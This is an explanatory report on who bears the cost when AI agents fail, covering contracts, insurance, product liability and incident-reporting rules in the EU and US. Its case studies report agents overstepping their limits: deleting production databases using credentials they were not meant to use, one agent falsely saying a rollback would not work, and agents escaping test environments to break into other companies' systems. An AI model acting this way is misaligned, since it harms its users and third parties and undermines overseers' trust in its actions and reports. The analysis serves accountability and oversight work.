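Whether a clerk reads those drafts properly depends partly on who pays when one is wrong. An agent's mistake often hurts one person first but ends up costing someone else money, so it helps to trace the loss in steps: who is harmed first, whom that person can claim from under a contract or the general law, and whether that party can pass the cost on to a supplier or an insurer. Each party bears whatever part of its loss it cannot recover.

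### Following one loss

PocketOS, a small American company that sells reservation software to car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. According to founder Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

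The rental firms were hurt next. Their customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway recovered the data on Sunday from separate disaster backups, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. PocketOS avoided most of the permanent damage but still lost the weekend. Neither Crane nor Leib mentions any payment to the rental firms or to the people waiting at their counters.

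Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a credential that allowed any action, but he acknowledged that the agent had used an old interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Both could be partly right, which is why the injured person's position matters.

| Who is hurt | Example | Contract with the deployer | Usual route to compensation |
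|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | PocketOS loses its database | Not applicable | A claim against its suppliers, up to any cap; its own insurance |
| The deployer's customers | A rental firm can't find its bookings | Yes | A claim against the deployer |
| Third parties with no contract | Software ranks a job applicant too low | Usually none | The law on negligence, discrimination or defective products |
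| The wider public | Many services fail at once because they use the same model | None | Often none, because each person's loss is small or hard to prove |

Some third parties have no connection with the deployer. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Nobody reported any damage, but the companies attacked had not agreed to be involved.

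### What business contracts leave with the deployer

A deployer's contract with its model provider usually limits what it can claim from the provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. A company that pays $6,000 a year and suffers a $100,000 loss could therefore recover at most $6,000, and perhaps nothing if the loss consists of missing data and cancelled orders. The limits apply only as far as the law allows, so a court could set some of them aside.

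An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if a third party alleges that their use of the service, or what it produces, infringes intellectual property. This indemnity may protect a customer sued by a publisher over copied text, but not one sued by a rental firm over vanished bookings. In turn, the customer has to defend Anthropic against claims about forbidden uses or data the customer supplied.

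The terms also make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The deployer is therefore responsible for supervision and bears most of the cost if that supervision fails.

Larger buyers can ask for better terms in a signed amendment. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers advise employers that buy hiring software to look at warranties, indemnities and audit rights. A small firm that clicks "accept" has little chance of changing the terms, and it may not have a contract with the model's provider. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so any claim for breach of contract would most naturally start with Cursor.

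A liability cap binds only the parties that agreed to it. A job applicant who never signed Anthropic's terms can sue for whatever the law allows, but only if a law applies to their case.

### Whether insurers cover agents

In 2026, whether insurance covers losses caused by AI agents depends on the kind of policy. Some policies cover these losses, some exclude them, and many don't mention AI.

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or, say, libels a competitor. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt, and it now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes coverage for injury, property damage and advertising claims, which include libel. Another removes coverage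 only for advertising claims, and the third applies to products and completed work. Insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but in July one of the people who drafted them did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

The exclusions could be broad. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained model that can create text or code, which covers the model in nearly every AI agent. A presenter warned that the wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a part. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage.

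Between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers selling professional liability insurance, which pays for bad advice or faulty services, went from not mentioning AI in their policies towards either explicit cover or absolute exclusions, according to research by the broker Willis cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The insurer Berkley has written one of the broadest exclusions, which applies to the use or development of AI, and also offers it for directors' liability insurance.

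Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies rather than added exclusions. QBE, for example, still pays if an AI failure leads to an ordinary cyber incident. But cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can do damage with access that its owner gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) begins with a difficult case, PocketOS, in which no outsider broke in and the credential belonged to the company, but nobody had meant the agent to use it.

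Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations, the losses that a single deployer could do least to prevent.

Companies can buy separate insurance policies for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Armilla AI (2026), which sells such policies, offers up to $25 million in cover and includes autonomous agents. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, but it also reports that supply is limited.

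Most of the exposure is still in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* says the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company put this "silent" share above 90% in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and many have lost cover anyway. Her claim calls for the same caution, because her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters.

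A policy that doesn't mention AI can help the policyholder, because it may cover losses that it doesn't exclude. But in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick warns of gaps in coverage, because insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently and no single one covers everything. A deployer therefore has to check all its policies at each renewal, since its coverage may have changed.

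### What protects a consumer

A household can't negotiate with its provider and is unlikely to have insurance against an agent's mistakes. Its contract may also make it liable. Individuals who use Claude.ai accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) instead of the commercial terms. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause in which users agree to indemnify Anthropic for liabilities arising from their breach of the terms, and counts similar clauses on 233 platforms.

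Consumer law restricts liability caps. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Britain has similar rules. The result depends on the clause and the facts. A business that accepts a harsh cap usually can't rely on these rules. American consumers depend more on state law and on whether judges will refuse to enforce very one-sided terms.

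Payment law helps mainly against thieves and dishonest sellers. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50. In Britain, the card company shares the seller's liability for many credit-card purchases above £100. But if an agent that has been given someone's card orders the wrong sofa, the bank can argue that the cardholder authorised the agent to buy, and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. The cardholder's best remedy may be to cancel within the 14 days that EU and British law allow for most online purchases, though they may have to pay to return the sofa.

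Product liability is changing too. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

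The directive explicitly treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, but it does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If OpenClaw deletes someone's files, that person might therefore have no manufacturer to claim from, even though few consumer agents can act more freely.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Claimants don't need to have bought the product, so the directive can help a bystander with no contract.

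The directive treats property and data differently when they are used for work. It excludes property used *exclusively* for professional purposes, so the self-employed plumber could claim for a laptop she also uses at home. The 2022 proposal would have treated data the same way (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). The final text drops "exclusively" for data, so it excludes any data with a professional use. If a defective agent wiped her laptop, she could claim for her family photographs but not for an address book she also used for customers.

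PocketOS could not claim under the directive because it is a company and used its database for business. The directive also would not cover a consumer agent's most likely mistakes, such as overpaying a bill or booking the wrong week, because they don't injure anyone or destroy anything.

### Who paid in four other cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund. Lemkin lost time, and Replit bore the refund and the repairs. If the data had been lost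 permanently, refunding the price of the tool would not have made up for the loss.

Documented losses from consumer agents are much harder to find. Crane mentions a person who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, the operating system, applications and personal data. The account is second-hand and omits whether anyone compensated the owner. Unlike a company, which has to answer to customers when its data vanish, a student can lose a dissertation without anyone else recording it.

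*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. According to the decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages.

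The chatbot answered questions but took no actions, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have used AI at all. The ruling is still a useful guide for customer-facing agents because the tribunal treated a chatbot's statement like a statement on an ordinary web page. But Moffatt had to pursue a small sum for about 15 months after the booking.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them because of race, age or disability. They have received no compensation so far. The case tests whether a supplier can be liable along with the employers that use its software. Workday's tools rank and sort applications, so many of them would not count as AI agents, but the legal question is the same for agents.

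In June 2026 the federal court in California let most of the contested claims go ahead. Duane Morris' lawyers explain that, under California law, a company that acts on an employer's behalf can be directly liable for its own discrimination. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an earlier ruling had accepted a similar theory under federal law, partly to avoid loopholes in liability. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

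Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also argues that employers made the decisions, and that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. The judge will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

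Workday may be right about many of these applicants. But applicants are in a difficult position, because a rejection looks the same whether a person or a program caused it, and they have no access to the records that could settle the matter.

### Do firms take care because they bear their own losses?

The rental firms, Moffatt and the applicants all depended on precautions that someone else chose. This weakens the argument that businesses will be careful with agents because they bear the harm from their own mistakes.

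Suppose an agent is certain to make an error that causes $1,000 in harm. A deployer that has to pay the full amount would rationally spend up to $1,000 to prevent the error. If it has to pay only $300, it would spend up to $300, and if it pays nothing, it would spend nothing, even though the harm is the same in all three cases.

Suppose an agent would make 20 such errors a year without precautions. A spending limit costs $1,000 and prevents eight of them, at $125 each. Spot checks cost $3,000 and prevent six more, at $500 each. Reviewing every unusual case costs $3,200 and prevents four more, at $800 each. Only a second full review, for $4,000, would prevent the last two.

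| Deployer pays per error | Spends on prevention | Errors left | Deployer's losses | Other people's losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7,200 | 2 | $2,000 | $0 | $9,200 |
| $300 | $1,000 | 12 | $3,600 | $8,400 | $13,000 |
| $0 | $0 | 20 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Even a deployer that bears all the losses leaves two errors, because preventing them would cost $2,000 each. If the deployer pays only $300 per error, its own bill falls from $9,200 to $4,600, but the total cost rises by $3,800. The manager who drops the spot checks is therefore making a reasonable decision by the firm's own accounts. In the earlier inequality for when an agent pays for itself, L is only the deployer's share of these losses.

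A deployer might also pay $300 because an insurer pays the other $700. The insurer then has a reason to demand precautions or charge careless customers more. But it needs to know which precautions work, and Claims Journal reports that insurers have little claims history for pricing these risks.

A deployer often pays a smaller share of the harm than it owes. If only one in ten customers in Moffatt's position made a claim, the airline would pay an average of about C$65 for each misled customer. A small company also can't pay more than it has. If it owns $50,000 and its agent could cause $1 million of damage, others bear most of that risk.

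Firms can also misjudge losses that fall on them, and the prospect of a loss encourages care only when a firm knows about the danger. PocketOS had a strong reason to protect its database, yet it kept a powerful credential in an ordinary file. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News.

Job applicants, tenants and patients may have the least protection. They don't choose the agent, may never learn that it affected them, and often have no contract with its provider. The employer or landlord saves money through faster screening, while a wrongly rejected applicant misses out on a job or a home. A patient physically injured by a defective product can use product-liability law, but one whose insurer wrongly refuses to fund treatment may have almost as little protection as a job applicant, at least until the refusal makes them ill.

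American applicants also face legal obstacles. They can challenge a hiring tool by showing disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. HR Dive reports that Workday has argued that two federal appeals courts denied applicants this kind of claim under the age-discrimination law, although the court in which Mobley sued took the opposite view in 2017. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants therefore have to rely more on private lawsuits.

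Defenders of the original argument can reply that a failure exposes deployers to reputational damage as well as legal liability. Reputation matters to software companies: Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, Railway changed its deletion process, and Replit added safeguards after Lemkin complained in public. Suppose that each error in the example has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public and costing the deployer $2,500 in lost business. That adds $250 to the expected cost of every error. The deployer that otherwise pays nothing now buys the spending limit, and the one that pays $300 adds spot checks. But the calculation works only if victims can recognise the error and make others listen, and an applicant rejected without explanation can do neither.

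Large customers can use contracts to make suppliers take more care. A hospital group might refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier accepts a higher cap on its liability and allows audits, and smaller customers could benefit if the supplier improves the product for everyone. But the hospital group will bargain hardest over its own losses. It has a strong reason to protect patients only where harm to them could expose it to lawsuits, regulatory action or bad press.

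Regulators can act for people who have no bargaining power. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, Australia's prudential and securities regulators each wrote to the financial industry about failures in AI governance. A letter doesn't compensate anyone, but a bank that expects an inspection has a reason to check decisions that its customers wouldn't think to question. Regulators seldom watch employers and landlords as closely as they watch banks.

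## Establishing what must be reported and who can see failures

Unless regulators learn about failures, they cannot protect people who have no bargaining power. Neither the European Union nor the United States imposes a general duty to report an AI agent's failures. Deployers and developers face narrower rules, most of them written for other purposes, and many failures fall outside all of these rules.

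To work out what a deployment would have to report, you can start with a failure it could plausibly cause and ask whether it would harm personal data, money, someone's health or a service that others rely on. The reporting duties also depend on who the deployer is, because banks, hospitals and listed companies have duties that other firms don't. They depend too on whether the EU's AI Act treats the task as high-risk, as it does the screening of job applicants, and whether the model's developer has a duty of its own. For each rule that applies, you can then write down who reports, to whom, how soon and whether the public finds out.

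The table does this for the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom and how soon | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, use of high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployer | A serious incident | The provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Not routinely |
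| EU AI Act, supply of high-risk systems (same dates in practice) | Provider | A serious incident that the system probably caused | National authority or the EU's AI Office, within 15 days; 10 for a death; two for the widest harms | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Model developer | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office, without undue delay | Not routinely |
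| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (since January 2026) | Model developer | A critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York's equivalent (from January 2027) | Large model developer | A safety incident | A state office, within 72 hours | Yearly reports by the state |
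| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | Loss, destruction or disclosure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority, within 72 hours | The people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major IT incident | Financial supervisor, within four hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of noticing it | Clients whose financial interests suffer |
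| US securities rules | Listed company | A material cybersecurity incident | A public filing, within four business days of judging it material | Yes |
| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Hospitals, health insurers and similar bodies | Improper access to or disclosure of health records | Patients, within 60 days; the federal health department | Yes, if it affects 500 people or more |
| California's data breach law | Businesses that hold personal information | Someone acquires the data without authority | Affected residents, within 30 days; the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes, for the larger breaches |

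### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This last category may matter most for business agents. For example, a hiring agent that marks down older applicants can break discrimination law without physically injuring anyone. Industry has criticised the definition for leaving many of its terms vague.

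The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what an employer using such an agent would have to do. If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. It must also keep any of the agent's logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Telling applicants would remove one obstacle described in the previous section, because they would know what to ask about.

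Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm. The 15-day limit can run from the day the deployer became aware, so a deployer that waits ten days to tell the provider could leave it only five days to report. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities.

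None of this helps much yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses such as employment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 applies to almost nothing for now. Systems already in use before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, though replacing its underlying model might count as a significant change.

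The authorities are not fully ready either. The Future of Privacy Forum's review of the amended timetable, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, found that the Commission had not published its final guidance on serious incidents, which was due in August 2025, and that only a limited number of member states had told the Commission whom to contact. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers that build a system on their own model will report incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, rather than to national authorities. If OpenAI sold a hiring agent, it would report to the AI Office, while a specialist supplier using the same OpenAI model would normally report to a national authority. Two regulators could then receive reports of the same fault in the model without realizing that they were related.

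Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty also starts in December 2027. But agents that process invoices, issue refunds or write ordinary business software are not on the high-risk list, so these rules will never require reports on most of them.

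### When developers have to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that develop frontier models, roughly the models that took the most computing power to train. As enacted, SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of its model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's amended RAISE Act uses similar definitions.

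An incident in July 2026 showed how high that bar is. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

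OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The state still had other ways to get information. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. SB 53 also relies on documents that developers publish. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

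The EU's rule for developers is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (the most powerful general-purpose models) to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

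Two gaps in the EU's rules support that warning. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked the wiki. It explains that the EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, but sets no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without measurable consequences. The other gap is in the coverage of unreleased models, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

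Developers' reporting has varied too. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The first question suggests that the Commission did not have a complete record.

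Even a perfect version of these rules would miss most of what goes wrong in ordinary businesses. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient fix, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, stress that the system was working as designed. Nobody stole the model, and nothing suggests that it deceived its developer or came near a catastrophe. The problem was the agent's permissions, which the deployer sets. A developer can therefore comply with every rule in this part of the table even if its customers' agents regularly delete records.

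### Rules written for other purposes

Such errors are more likely to reach a regulator through laws that don't mention agents. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental destruction as well as theft. A firm whose agent wipes its customer list may have to notify the authority even if nobody outside the firm saw the data. A European firm that only stored the data for others, as PocketOS did for car-rental companies, would have to tell those clients, and each would decide whether to notify the authority. The Commission has proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to give it. The package containing that proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

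Under DORA, whether a firm must report an incident depends on the size of the disruption. An incident that affects a bank's critical services is usually major if it crosses two of several thresholds, which include two hours of downtime and €100,000 in costs. An agent that stops card payments for three hours and costs the bank €150,000 would cross both, but one that sends 40 customers the wrong refund would probably cross neither. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, to avoid duplicate reports, financial firms will also have to report an incident under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, as discriminatory lending would.

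In the United States, listed companies have to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2023, it said that an accident can qualify, so a company may have to report an incident even if no hacker was involved. But whether an incident is material depends on the size of the company. Losing a database could be material for a small listed software firm, while a 13-hour outage of one service is unlikely to be material for Amazon.

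HIPAA's breach notification rule covers the exposure of health records more than their loss. A hospital agent that emails one patient's test results to another has probably caused a reportable breach. If the agent deletes the results without exposing them to anyone, the hospital may have a serious safety problem but nothing to report under the rule.

These laws are useful because they apply whether a person, a script or an agent made the mistake, but that also makes them a poor way to count agents' failures. A firm can often describe the lost data and the remedy without saying that an agent was involved, and the regulator may then file the case under human error or a software fault.

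### One deletion at a firm and at home

Suppose an agent at a wholesaler is clearing out duplicate files and deletes the payroll and customer records, along with the only recent backup. Also suppose a similar agent on someone's personal laptop deletes family photographs and several years of tax documents.

| What the agent deleted | Reports in the EU | Reports in California |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's payroll and customer records | To the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk; to staff or customers if the risk is high | Usually none; a public filing if the firm is listed and the loss is material |
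| The private person's photographs and tax papers | None from the owner | None |

In the EU, what the wholesaler must report depends on the consequences for people. If staff go unpaid because nobody can reconstruct the payroll, the firm has 72 hours to notify the authority and should probably tell the staff. If it restores everything within an hour, it may only need to record the breach internally. If the agent had deleted only stock counts, the GDPR would not apply. The AI Act would add no duty in any of these cases, even after 2027, because tidying files is not a high-risk use.

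The Californian wholesaler will often have no report to file. The state's breach law applies when someone acquires personal information without authority, and deleting a file does not give anyone access to it. If the agent had copied the payroll to a public website before deleting it, the firm would have 30 days to tell the employees. SB 53 is irrelevant because the wholesaler did not develop the model and the loss is far too small to count as catastrophic.

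The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and the AI Act does not count a private user as a deployer. If the photographs were in a company's cloud storage, that company might have its own duty to report the loss. But it could argue that its security worked, since the agent used the owner's password and permissions. The owner can complain or post about the loss but does not have to do either.

The same mistake is therefore likely to be reported in one of the four instances, and that report goes to an authority that does not routinely publish individual cases.

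### Complaints and incident databases

Without compulsory reporting, the public record depends on voluntary reports. In the United States, consumers can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, or to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about financial products. They tend to complain when they notice a loss and know whom to blame. If an agent overpays every electricity bill by 3%, its user may not notice, and if it orders the wrong sofa, the user may blame the shop. Popular products also attract more complaints simply because more people use them.

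Voluntary databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases mainly from news reports and public submissions. They over-represent dramatic failures at well-known companies and victims with an audience. Millions of people saw a post by PocketOS's founder, but a firm that had the same problem and kept quiet on legal advice would not appear in the record. Bollinger and colleagues rate these databases as easy to use but only moderately valuable for detecting AI systems that escape human control. They rate publicly shared transcripts higher, and note that one project has used them to document hundreds of cases. Transcripts come disproportionately from people who watch their agent closely enough to see something strange and then post it, and agents that run in the background seldom have such users.

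Four quantities determine how many failures appear in any of these records:

reports = tasks × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Suppose business agents and consumer agents each attempt a million tasks and fail at 1% of them, or 10,000. Businesses notice half of their failures but report only 1% of those publicly, which gives 50 reports. Consumers notice a fifth of theirs and complain publicly about 5% of those, which gives 100. Consumer agents would look twice as dangerous, although the two are equally reliable. These numbers are invented, and a database built from business news could reverse the result.

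Companies' disclosures are similarly uneven. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent escapes from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies attacked and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting. In a record assembled this way, a developer that investigates and publishes its findings will look worse than one that does neither.

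### What providers can see

Model providers can't fully fill the gap, even though an agent that uses a cloud model contacts its provider at every step. The provider receives the agent's request to delete a file and whatever result the customer's software sends back, but it does not see that the file was the only copy. Anthropic acknowledged in its study of agents' autonomy that it could not reliably join separate API requests into sessions, so it may not be able to tell that a harmless-looking request belonged to a job that went wrong an hour earlier.

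Many businesses also access models through another company. For example, a firm can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon's documentation in late 2025 said that model developers could not see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Bedrock's detailed log of model calls was off by default. A firm that never turned it on might find after an accident that neither it nor the model's developer had a full record.

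Retention periods limit the evidence further. The table gives the standard terms at three leading providers as of late 2025. Providers revise these terms often and can set different ones for their strongest models, so a deployer should read the current terms for the model it uses, particularly if it relies on the provider's agreement to store nothing.

| Provider | Business use through the API | Consumer accounts |
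|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days; no storage by special agreement | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after the user deletes a conversation |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days; no storage for approved customers | Until the user deletes a conversation, then up to 30 days |
| Google | 55 days for paid use of the Gemini API | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off activity history |

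These retention periods have exceptions. If Anthropic's systems flagged material as a violation, the company could keep it for two years, and it could keep the scores from its safety filters for seven. Google could keep conversations that human reviewers had read for up to three years. A court can also override the terms. In 2025, one ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations during a copyright case.

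A firm that discovers a wrong payment at its annual audit may therefore find that the provider deleted the relevant requests 11 months earlier. The firm can depend only on its own logs, and the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for high-risk systems would not have required it to keep them long enough. A provider may hold a longer history of a household's agent than of a company's, but that doesn't mean anyone checks it for overpaid bills, and the household may not know there are records to request.

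Agents that people run on their own machines are even harder to observe. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can see less when a deployment mixes cloud and local software than when it runs entirely in the cloud, and least when everything is local. OpenClaw on a home computer is a mixed case if it calls a cloud model. If its owner switches to a model running on that computer, no model provider receives any data from it.

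### Whether to require more reports

The best argument for wider reporting is that a single deployer rarely sees enough failures to spot a pattern. Suppose a flaw in a popular agent destroys important records at one firm in a thousand each month. One firm would wait about 83 years, on average, to see it happen. If 5,000 firms used the agent and reported to the same place, about five reports would arrive in the first month. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists this kind of early warning as the first purpose of the AI Act's incident rules, followed by making providers accountable. Firms could also learn from each other, as mines do from the summaries that Western Australia's regulator publishes.

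Confidentiality is a serious objection, though mostly to publishing reports rather than collecting them. A useful account of the PocketOS deletion must explain where the agent found the credential and what the credential could do, which would also help someone attack any firm with the same weakness. Regulators can delay publication until firms have fixed the flaw, or publish only totals, as California plans to. Firms may also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The Commission's template for model developers makes clear, act legal notes, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop an injured customer from suing.

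Over-reporting could do more damage than secrecy. The firm in the earlier example, with 50,000 tasks a year and a 97% success rate, has 1,500 failures a year. If 5,000 such firms reported every failure, the regulator would receive 7.5 million reports a year, most of them about misread invoices. Requiring reports only for failures with specified effects would avoid this. The rule could cover permanent loss of records, unauthorised payments above a set sum, and access to another organisation's systems. Each of these is easier to recognise than a "serious incident", and a small firm would rarely need to report one and could do so on a one-page form.

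Incident reports still wouldn't show how many tasks agents complete. A proposal for robots and other AI with a physical body comes closer. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes that large deployers, installers, and platform operators regularly file standard disclosures about normal operation. Each disclosure would list the system and model version, the provider and installer, the site, the kinds of task affected, the hours the system ran, and changes to workflow and staffing. Regulators would combine the figures by sector and restrict access to commercially sensitive details.

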